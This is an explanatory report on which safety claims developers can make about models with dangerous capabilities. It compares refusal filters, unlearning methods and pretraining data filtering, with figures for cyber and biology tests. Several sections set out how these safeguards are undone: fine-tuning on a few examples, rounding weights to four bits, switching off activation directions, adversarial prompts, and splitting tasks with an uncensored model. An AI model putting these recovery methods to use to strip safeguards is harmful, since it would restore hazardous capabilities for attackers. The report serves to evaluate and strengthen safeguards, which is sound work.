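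The method requires a task whose difficult parts look innocent and a second model that won't refuse to do the rest. Such a model is easy to find, since anyone can download thousands of open-weight models without refusals. Whether the difficult parts look innocent depends on the subject. If the difficult step is plainly dangerous, such as building an exploit for a specific target, a filter on the capable model still gets in the way. If it looks innocent, the developer can truthfully say that its service never produced a forbidden answer, even if the service did most of the work for an attack.

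### The strongest claim a filter supports

On the published evidence, OpenAI could claim that in July 2026 the GPT-5.6 Sol service blocked most high-risk cyber requests in a difficult test set, and that none of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak. As part of the same claim, it could say that skilled testers with inside information about the filters had found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours, and that OpenAI had worked to block the ones they reported. A customer or regulator could use this claim to judge which kinds of attacker the filters will probably stop and which they may only delay.

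A claim that rests on filters is also a claim about a service, although developers don't always word it that way. In June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, unlike Mythos 5, "provides no such unique offensive capabilities." That can be true of the product customers use, but not of the weights Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5.

The claim covers only access that goes through the filters. It doesn't cover vetted customers for whom the developer has lifted the blocks, or employees who use an unfiltered version. The claim also needs a date because filters can change, as Anthropic's biology filter did in August.

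A claim that rests on filters doesn't cover stolen or published copies of the weights, which run without the filters. Davies reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't use tests of its filters to show that the public will be unable to do something with the model.

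## Claims that rest on unlearning after training

A limit on what a model can do stays with its weights only if the developer builds it into them. Unlearning is an attempt to do this to a finished model with a short round of further training. The aim is for the model to behave as if it had never read certain material. Training a new model without that material would achieve this, but it takes weeks or months for a large model. In most published experiments, unlearning has hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights.

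The developer prepares a forget set of texts on what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more dangerous, and a retain set of texts on what it should keep, such as general biology.

### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text, a number that is high when the model gives the text a low probability. The simplest unlearning methods raise the loss on the forget set and hold it down on the retain set:

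minimise L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and λ sets the weight given to forgetting relative to keeping. In the gradient ascent version, the loss on the forget set can rise without limit, which wrecks the model when there is no retain term. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on a model trained on news articles, and its score on the material it should have kept fell to zero.

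Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. For each text x in the forget set, it minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p(x) / p₀(x))^β)

where p(x) is the probability the model now gives the text and p₀(x) the probability it gave before unlearning. At the start, NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the push drops to about 18 percent of its initial strength once p(x) has fallen to a ten-billionth of p₀(x). A 100-word passage gets there when each word becomes about a fifth less likely.

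Both methods can change any weight in the model, but they change each one very little. To protect the model's other abilities, researchers use learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment) of 0.00001 or less. Llama 3 8B's peak rate in ordinary training was 0.0003, at least 30 times as high.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activity instead of its output. It picks an early layer, such as the seventh in the small open-weight model Zephyr 7B, and trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activity there:

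minimise ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

In this formula, h(x) is the list of numbers the layer produces for a text, h₀(x) is the list the original model produced, u is a fixed random direction, and c scales it. The first term pushes the activity on forget-set text x_f towards the random target. The second term, with weight α, keeps the activity on retain-set text x_r as it was. Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* explains that this is meant to make the hazardous text harder for later layers to process. The model typically writes gibberish on those subjects. RMU changes the weights in only a few early layers, so anything stored in the later layers remains.

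Circuit breaking, a closely related method, turns the model's representation of unwanted content until it is at right angles to the original, so h(x_f) · h₀(x_f) = 0. It does not use a random target.

Other methods prepare the model for tampering. The developer simulates an attack A, such as a round of fine-tuning, and trains the model so that even the most successful attack recovers little:

minimise L_retain(θ) − λ · min_A L_forget(A(θ))

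*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes robust unlearning as a min-max problem, because the developer minimises what the attacker tries to maximise. The training is meant to move the weights into a region where small further changes do not make the knowledge accessible again. It may protect only against the attacks the developer simulated. One early method, TAR, stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024).

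### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

A model that answers wrongly may have lost the facts, or may only have learned not to produce them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights should come out the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training, and nobody could work out the year from them. Formally, the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y share no information:

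I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger test for it by retraining. They divide a set of facts into five parts, choosing facts so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. They apply an unlearning method to all five parts, retrain the model on four, and question it about the fifth. If the facts in the fifth part return, they must have been in the weights all along, because the retraining can't have taught them.

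Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 157 questions in each part. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and the answers to general-knowledge and WMDP questions, with overlapping WMDP questions removed. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. They used plain prose for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining, since a model that has lost a fact should lack it in any format.

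For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options scores 25 percent. If the original model scored 70 percent and the unlearned one 62 percent, for example, the ratio would be 89 percent, but only 82 percent of the accuracy above guessing would have returned. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent.

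The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning just before the unlearning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. This was only one dataset, but it fits the finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning tends to add a thin layer on top of what a model already knows, which later training may easily remove. It also casts doubt on popular tests of unlearning such as TOFU, in which a model learns about fictional authors and then unlearns them. A method can do well on TOFU and still fail on knowledge from pretraining, where most hazardous knowledge comes from.

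Retraining can reveal hidden knowledge, but it can't prove that knowledge is gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some facts would leave the others hidden. The test also doesn't work for skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example, since nobody can divide it into independent facts and teach four-fifths of them. A claim that a model has unlearned hacking, which is largely a skill, is therefore harder to check than one about facts in biology.

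### Recovery from a handful of examples

An attacker may need very little data to undo unlearning. Łucki and colleagues took versions of Zephyr 7B that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned them on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contained none of the forgotten material. For comparison, they did the same to a version trained to refuse questions about hazardous biology. The original model, before unlearning or refusal training, scored 64.4 percent on the biology questions in WMDP.

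| Treatment | Score after treatment | After ten retain-set examples | With an adversarial text before each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 49.0% |

The fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than two points. With 1,000 examples, all three recovered completely. Łucki and colleagues also restored RMU's score to 64.7 percent without changing any weights, by switching off certain directions in the model's internal activity. Arditi and colleagues had removed refusals in much the same way. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge.

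How fast the knowledge returns depends on the data used to retrain the model. Łucki and colleagues restored RMU's score to 62.4 percent with five question-and-answer examples from the forget set. When Tian and Zhou used passages from the original papers instead, five examples raised it only to about 41 percent, but 15 undid the unlearning almost completely. In their tests, 500 passages of general Wikipedia text barely affected RMU. A developer that tests only one kind of training data could easily report that a model resists relearning when another kind would restore the knowledge.

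When further training improves an unlearned model's answers, a comparison with a model that was never trained on the material can show whether the knowledge was still there. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for image classifiers, which were practical to retrain from scratch. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about 50 percent of the images in the forget set. Further training on the retain set alone raised this to nearly 100 percent, although it included none of the forgotten images. A classifier retrained from scratch without those images stayed at 50 percent after the same training, so the difference must come from something the unlearning had left in the weights. Few developers could make this comparison for a large language model, since it requires a second model trained without the material.

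### Recovery by rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return when nobody is attacking the model. People who run a model on their own hardware often quantize it first, which means rounding the weights so that they take up less memory. The simplest method works like this for a block of weights stored in N bits each:

step = largest weight in the block / 2^(N−1)

rounded weight = step × (weight / step, rounded to a whole number)

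Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a block whose largest weight is 200. Real weights are far smaller, but only the proportions matter. At four bits, the step is 200/8, or 25. A weight of 30 is 1.2 steps, so it rounds to one step, or 25. If unlearning has moved that weight to 33, or 1.32 steps, it still rounds to 25 and the change disappears. At eight bits, the step is 200/128, or about 1.56. The old weight becomes 29.69 and the new one 32.81, so the change survives.

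In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how much unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain term changed the weights of a version of Llama 2 7B. The weights changed by about 0.00003 on average, and 83 percent did not change. The gap between adjacent four-bit values was 0.268, about 9,000 times the average change. A change that small alters a weight's rounded value only if the weight lies right next to a rounding boundary, and few did. More than 99.9 percent of the weights had the same value as in the original model after both were rounded.

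*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that had unlearned a set of BBC articles kept about 13 percent of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54 percent when their weights were rounded to four bits. These percentages match the models' scores for continuing the articles word for word, on which the original scored 58.4. A model retrained without the articles scored 20.8, or 36 percent of the original, because some news prose is predictable. The unlearned models did worse than the retrained model at full precision, which suggests that they were suppressing the text. Rounding lowered the original's score to 34.2, and the rounded unlearned models averaged 31.5, so they could recite nearly as much as the rounded original. Zhang and colleagues report a larger rise,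 from 21 to 83 percent, for unlearning methods that protect other abilities. They found little recovery at eight bits, but knowledge still returned at four bits under two more sophisticated rounding methods.

A regulator might test the full-precision version of an unlearned model and find none of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, while the public uses a four-bit version that still has it. Developers who claim that a model has unlearned something should state which precisions the claim covers.

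Researchers proposed several cures in 2026. Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, add the rounded model Q(θ) to the training objective:

minimise −L_forget(θ) − α · L_forget(Q(θ)) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The forgetting then persisted after rounding to four bits, with accuracy on the forget set at about 4 percent. But accuracy on the retain set was also under 5 percent, compared with 52 percent for plain gradient ascent, so the model had lost nearly everything. Khan and Sohel found no setting that combined good forgetting, a useful model and resistance to rounding. They studied small trainable add-ons to an already rounded model and saw recovery only when they did not merge the add-ons into it.

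Mishra and Mehreen force the unlearned model's outputs to differ from the original's by at least a set amount. In their own results, this lowered the four-bit model's score for reciting forgotten news only from 24.4 to 24.2 at best, and most settings made it worse. Wang and colleagues did better by simulating rounding on the most sensitive weights and updating only the layers that matter most for forgetting. In one of their comparisons, the four-bit model's score on questions about the forgotten articles fell from 50.1 to 28.3. Its score on material it should have kept also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8, though this was close to the 34.2 that ordinary unlearning achieved at full precision.

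Other methods look more promising. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a four-bit score of 5.8 for reciting the news articles, well below the 20.1 of a rounded model that was never trained on them. *KUDA* (2026) found that forgetting largely persisted after rounding on WMDP as well, with some loss of general ability at four bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) made unlearning more resistant to rounding by applying it through small add-on matrices, but the results varied with the method and the dataset. Developers may well be able to solve the rounding problem, and they can at least check for it easily before release. That check doesn't show whether the unlearning would hold if an attacker retrained the model.

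### How much of the recovered knowledge is genuine

Most of these experiments measure recovery with multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the right letter without understanding why. In 2026 a researcher tested this on six versions of Llama 3 8B, each unlearned with a different method. Switching off internal directions linked to the forgotten biology raised the RMU version's score from 28 to 54 percent, compared with 73 percent for the original model. The researcher then had the model explain each answer that had changed. Only 40 percent of the explanations supported the correct answer, compared with 47 percent for a variant of RMU. The rest contradicted the chosen answer, did not support it or made no sense.

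Even on questions the unlearned models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 percent of their explanations were sound, though the samples were small. This suggests that part of the incoherence came from damage done by unlearning and not from a failed recovery. Łucki and colleagues had similarly noticed that the adversarial texts could get a model to discuss forgotten subjects again, but that its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

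Recovery figures based on multiple-choice scores are probably too high. That is a reason to doubt that an attacker gets back the full original model, but it gives little support to a claim that the knowledge is gone. An attacker could also continue training until the model's explanations improved.

The same experiments show that a low score on hazardous knowledge can make unlearning look more successful than it was. One of the six versions scored 26 percent on hazardous biology and 25 percent on general knowledge because it was guessing at everything. After training on school mathematics problems, both scores rose to about 54 percent. Another version had stopped refusing harmful requests in a standard test, although the original model refused 98 percent of them. Since unlearning can damage both general ability and refusals, a developer that reports successful unlearning should publish measures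 of both alongside the forgetting score.

### Methods that resist relearning for longer

Newer methods slow attackers down. After fine-tuning on ten forget-set passages, Zephyr scored 33 percent on hazardous biology with Tian and Zhou's method and 48 percent with RMU. After 50 passages, its score with Tian and Zhou's method reached 58 percent, not far below the original 65. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a score of 36 percent after 60 examples, compared with 63 percent for plain NPO. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes a method that also reduces recovery when the attacker retrains all the weights, though recovery still grows with the share of forgotten material in the attacker's data.

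Researchers disagree about what makes a model resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues found that models tended to be more resistant the further unlearning had moved their weights from the original values. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Chen, Hsieh and colleagues objected that random damage also moves the weights a long way. They argue that it matters more which weights change. Fine-tuning can move a weight only if the training data activates the part of the model that feeds into it. If unlearning changes weights that respond to the forgotten material but hardly at all to other text, training on other text will leave those changes in place. Across 30 unlearned models, a score based on this idea predicted recovery much better than distance did (a rank correlation of −0.78, against −0.36).

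Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method that sets the chosen weights to zero. They tested it on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, using a 14-billion-weight model that originally scored 58.3 percent. RMU lowered the score only to 47.9 percent, and training on the retain set brought it back to 55.2 percent. The new method lowered the score to 42.9 percent, and it was 41.7 percent after the same training. However, the new method also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 78.8 to 66.8 percent. The model's cybersecurity score was still far above guessing, so it had lost only part of its cybersecurity knowledge. The argument about inactive weights is also weaker against an attacker who has some of the forgotten material, because training on that material makes the weights active again. In tests with fictional authors, the method still resisted such attackers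 much better than RMU.

Making unlearning resistant to relearning often reduces a model's general ability. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods tuned to forget about equally well on WMDP. One relearning-resistant method lowered the model's MMLU score from about 58 percent to 53.5, and the most damaging one lowered it to 41. A developer would find it hard to sell a model after a drop that large.

These results don't show how well the methods would work against a persistent attacker. The experiments used fixed attacks, often with a few dozen examples, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier defence against fine-tuning and restored the knowledge just by trying more training settings.

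### When attackers can only prompt the model

Unlearning does better against attackers who can send prompts but can't access the weights, which is the threat RMU was designed for. It doesn't depend on the model recognising bad intent, so a false story about a research project won't help an attacker if the model can't produce the answer. It can also back up a filter, since a jailbreak that gets past the filter may still produce only nonsense about the subject.

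The protection is not complete. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial texts that raised RMU's score to 53.9 percent through the prompt alone, although they needed access to the weights to find them. An attacker could look for such texts on an open-weight version and use them wherever the same model runs as a service. Deeb and Roger also cite work in which people broke RMU with hand-written jailbreaks after many automated attacks had failed.

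Users can also recover unlearned knowledge by supplying related facts in their prompts. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods this way, using facts about a fictional author the model was meant to forget. A single multi-turn conversation completely reversed the unlearning from one method. With the best method, which the paper itself proposes, the model revealed almost nothing. The test had only 40 questions, and the model had learned about the author's life through fine-tuning, and such knowledge seems the easiest to remove.

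The developer of a closed model can also decline to sell fine-tuning of the unlearned version. If it does sell fine-tuning, screening customers' data protects the unlearning no more reliably than it protects the model's refusals.

### What a developer can say about an unlearned model

The evidence supports a claim about how hard it is to get the knowledge back. For a closed model, a developer might write:

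> The version of Model X released on 4 January 2027, which we do not offer for fine-tuning, scores below 30 percent on the named biology test. A skilled outside team with four weeks and no access to the weights could not raise its score above 35 percent by prompting.

A team that reached 36 percent under those conditions would refute the claim. The developer should also publish the model's score on general knowledge, so that readers can see that the model still works on other subjects. It should have experts read some of the model's written answers too, because multiple-choice answers alone may overstate or understate what the model knows.

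For an open-weight model, the claim has to hold after the weights are rounded or retrained. The developer could state that the score stays below 35 percent at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and after a skilled team has spent a stated sum on fine-tuning, both with unrelated text and with part of the forget set. Judging by published results, the older methods would fail after fine-tuning on a few dozen examples at most, and the newer ones have not yet been tested against a determined attacker. To make the stronger claim that the knowledge is gone, the developer would have to show that restoring it takes about as much data and effort as teaching it to a similar model that never had it.

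## Claims that rest on never teaching the capability

If a developer leaves a subject out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of uncovering knowledge already in the weights. Experiments on small models support this approach for factual knowledge. The approach is much less effective for skills such as hacking, which a model can pick up from general training in programming and reasoning.

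### Training a model without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some with text on potentially dangerous biology and some without it. The UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, collaborated on the project.

The researchers filtered the data with a keyword list and then a classifier. To build the list, they had another language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on subjects such as modifying viruses. They kept 6,178 terms that appeared often in those papers compared with general biology papers. A simple program then searched every training document and flagged those that contained enough of the terms. About 92 percent of the documents weren't flagged and went straight into the training data. The classifier, a small language model trained to recognise hazardous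 biology, scored each flagged document from 0 to 1. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.01, so they removed even documents it rated as very probably harmless. The two steps together added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

They also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. In a test, the list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a much higher share than in ordinary web text, so harmless documents probably made up even more of what the filter removed from the real training data.

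Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The milder filter in the table used only the keyword list for most of training and added the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more science.

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
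|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on each test. The biology questions come from WMDP. For the multiple-choice column, O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. For the next column, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, so their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect skill at spotting plausible options.

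The unfiltered model didn't know much hazardous biology either. The researchers trained it only until it reached 50 percent on the full public test, so filtering only had to keep the model from learning a modest amount. A frontier model would learn more from whatever the filter missed, and would be better at inferring missing facts from related ones.

### How well the filtered models resisted retraining

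O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the missing subjects. They made two passes through the papers, totalling about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 weight updates. Attackers had typically needed only a few hundred updates to undo earlier defences, which developers applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore any of the filtered models' missing knowledge, although it soon undid circuit breaking.

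The filtered models did learn from the papers. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* reports that their performance could improve but was "still well below the no-filtering baseline" after 300 million tokens. The experiment ended before the attack had fully succeeded, so it doesn't show how much more training full recovery would take.

The researchers also tried to make the attack harder by teaching the model false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect information and mixed the results into the training data. This slowed relearning slightly at best and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers familiarised the model with the subject enough to help it guess.

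### What the attack would cost

Ten thousand updates sounds like a lot, but the computing is cheap. A standard estimate for the number of operations needed to train a model is

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The 6 covers about two operations per weight to process each token and four to work out the corrections. For the largest attack, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

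An H100 that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 8.6 hours. Pretraining the same model took about 1,800 times as much computation.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four runs. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be about $170. Maiwald and colleagues also describe 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, but by O'Brien's own summary, the $50 attack recovers only part of it.

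O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 updates could almost certainly run many more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, so O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get considerable help from experts. Dangerous material could be harder to collect than the papers in the experiment, which researchers chose as a fairly harmless stand-in.

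The attacker also needs someone who can fine-tune a model without wrecking it, and someone who knows enough biology to tell whether its answers are right. These requirements would stop many people from retraining the model themselves, but if someone else published a retrained copy, they could download it, as they already can with models stripped of their refusals.

### When the user supplies the knowledge

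A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the answer was in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. Circuit breaking therefore adds useful protection to a closed model without a fine-tuning service, but only weak protection to an open-weight model.

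O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. This is reassuring when a single abstract contains the answer, but less so when a capable AI agent can collect hundreds of papers and combine what they say, a case the experiment didn't test. A developer who bases an inability claim on data filtering should therefore say whether the testers gave the model reference material or access to a search engine.

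A developer could use the same weakness to serve legitimate researchers. It could keep papers on dangerous viruses in a separate database and let the model search it only when working for a vetted user.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the unwanted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead. The models, the largest of which had 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so medicine stood in for hazardous knowledge. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, the closest neighbouring subject.

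Deciding which tokens are medical is difficult because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret, and identified 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one. They trained a smaller classifier on these labels and used it to mark the medical tokens in the full training data. They then either left the marked tokens in the text without training the new model to predict them, or replaced each one with a placeholder.

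They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the placeholder version produced a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could have matched its grasp of medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, while their scores in other subjects stayed about the same.

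The 7,000-fold figure measures how little medicine the model learned from the filtered data. It doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need, because an attacker would fine-tune the model directly on medical text. Rathi and Radford tested that separately by counting how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, the placeholder version needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, the version that could read the medical tokens needed three times as many, and the model trained on filtered documents needed 1.5 times as many.

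In larger models, the attack took a smaller share of the original pretraining compute against every method, and the share fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method. If this trend continued, filtering's advantage over unlearning would grow with model size, even though undoing filtering would also take a smaller share of pretraining compute.

Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer other questions. The placeholder version declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model declined other questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer that filters documents should check for this indiscriminate refusal before adding refusals as a second safeguard.

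### Steering a subject into removable weights

Filters miss some documents, and the model learns from whatever gets through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method that copes better with such mistakes, called selective gradient masking. A gradient is the set of corrections that training calculates for a model's weights. The developer reserves a small share of the weights in each layer for the unwanted subject and treats the training text in three ways:

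- For text labelled as being about the subject, training discards the corrections to the ordinary weights and changes only the reserved ones.
- For text labelled harmless, training switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For text with no clear label, training updates all the weights.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This also removes much of what the model learned from documents the classifier missed, because once those weights have specialised in the subject, even unlabelled text about it mostly changes them. Shilov and colleagues first tested their method by removing Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Whenever some of the Spanish was unlabelled, the method removed the language more thoroughly than filtering did, though the model's English was slightly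 worse.

They then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights that they had trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore the lost performance, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. A strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology matched the 92 million, and a filter for biology alone reached 85 million. The method's main advantage over filtering was therefore that the model kept more of the other subjects for a given loss of biology. The method needed about 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

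Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by adding a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. A developer can train the model once and then switch on any combination of modules for a given customer. With data filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination, so the five versions they compared would have taken five training runs. The results held for models with up to 5 billion weights.

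When only half the training data had labels, a model with its modules removed predicted text on the missing subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model does after 85 percent. Even at the 60 percent level, a model is fairly good at predicting such text, partly because any model that knows the language can guess many of the words.

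A developer that serves such a model can say that the public version runs without the virology module. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic can make about Claude Fable 5, whose weights include the restricted abilities. But anyone who stole the complete model would also get the module, unless the developer stored it separately. For an open-weight release, the developer could delete the module before publishing the files. Roland and colleagues tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning per subject. They also don't know whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

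### Training against a subject during pretraining

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined data filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary pretraining updates to the weights, they made one update by gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, pushing the model to predict that text worse. The ordinary updates in between could repair damage to the model's other abilities.

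The table shows how many tokens of medical papers a model with about a billion weights needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the resources an attacker needed twentyfold compared with document filtering alone, but only threefold in the smallest model, which had 113 million weights. General performance barely changed, but the suppressed model did slightly worse in biology than a model trained with filtering alone.

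Two million tokens is still only 0.010 percent of the model's pretraining data, and by the formula above, an H100 could process it in about half a minute. Every method Glarou and Jaggi tested failed within their attack budget.

These numbers are much lower than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, partly because the experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and some of that improvement may come from learning how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether the model could answer questions. On medical questions, the suppressed model remained more resistant than the document-filtered one, but by the end of the longest attack it was no more resistant than the token-filtered one.

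### Protein models and public data

Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. These models learn from biological sequences much as a language model learns from text, for example by predicting the missing parts of a protein. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

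In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues tested how well this safeguard lasts by training protein models with up to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at three tasks involving viruses, including predicting how mutations affect a viral protein. Performance on other proteins hardly changed, and the effect on viral proteins was larger in bigger models.

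The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing proteins and recovered almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, cost $47 to $79, and used less than half a percent as much computing as pretraining. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

Most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker on a protein model doesn't have the difficulty finding data that O'Brien and colleagues count on. A developer that relies on filtering should estimate how hard the removed material is to find. If anyone can download it, the filter mainly protects against people who can't or won't fine-tune a model.

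Some of the ability came back even without the removed data. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63 percent of its gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. Its general knowledge of proteins partly carried over to viruses.

### Skills that grow out of general ability

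This kind of transfer is a much bigger problem for skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as scientific facts. They don't expect it to work for broad tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without specialised knowledge. Breaking into computers requires some specialised knowledge, but it also depends on understanding code, finding bugs and persisting through a long task. A developer can't leave those skills out of a model it wants to sell to programmers.

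Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes the model's skill at them to general improvements. With safeguards off, Opus 5 was far better at these tasks than its predecessor.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits in ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Full exploits in 250 attempts on Firefox's JavaScript engine | 22 | 131 | 221 |
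| Open-source targets where the model found at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into working attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks. It judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had access. Opus 5 completed one simulated attack in eight of ten attempts. In another, which included basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5.

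The networks had weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can use many of these without writing a sophisticated new exploit, which may be why Opus 5 came closer to Mythos 5 there. The simulations also had no human defenders, so they don't show that Opus 5 could break into a well-run company.

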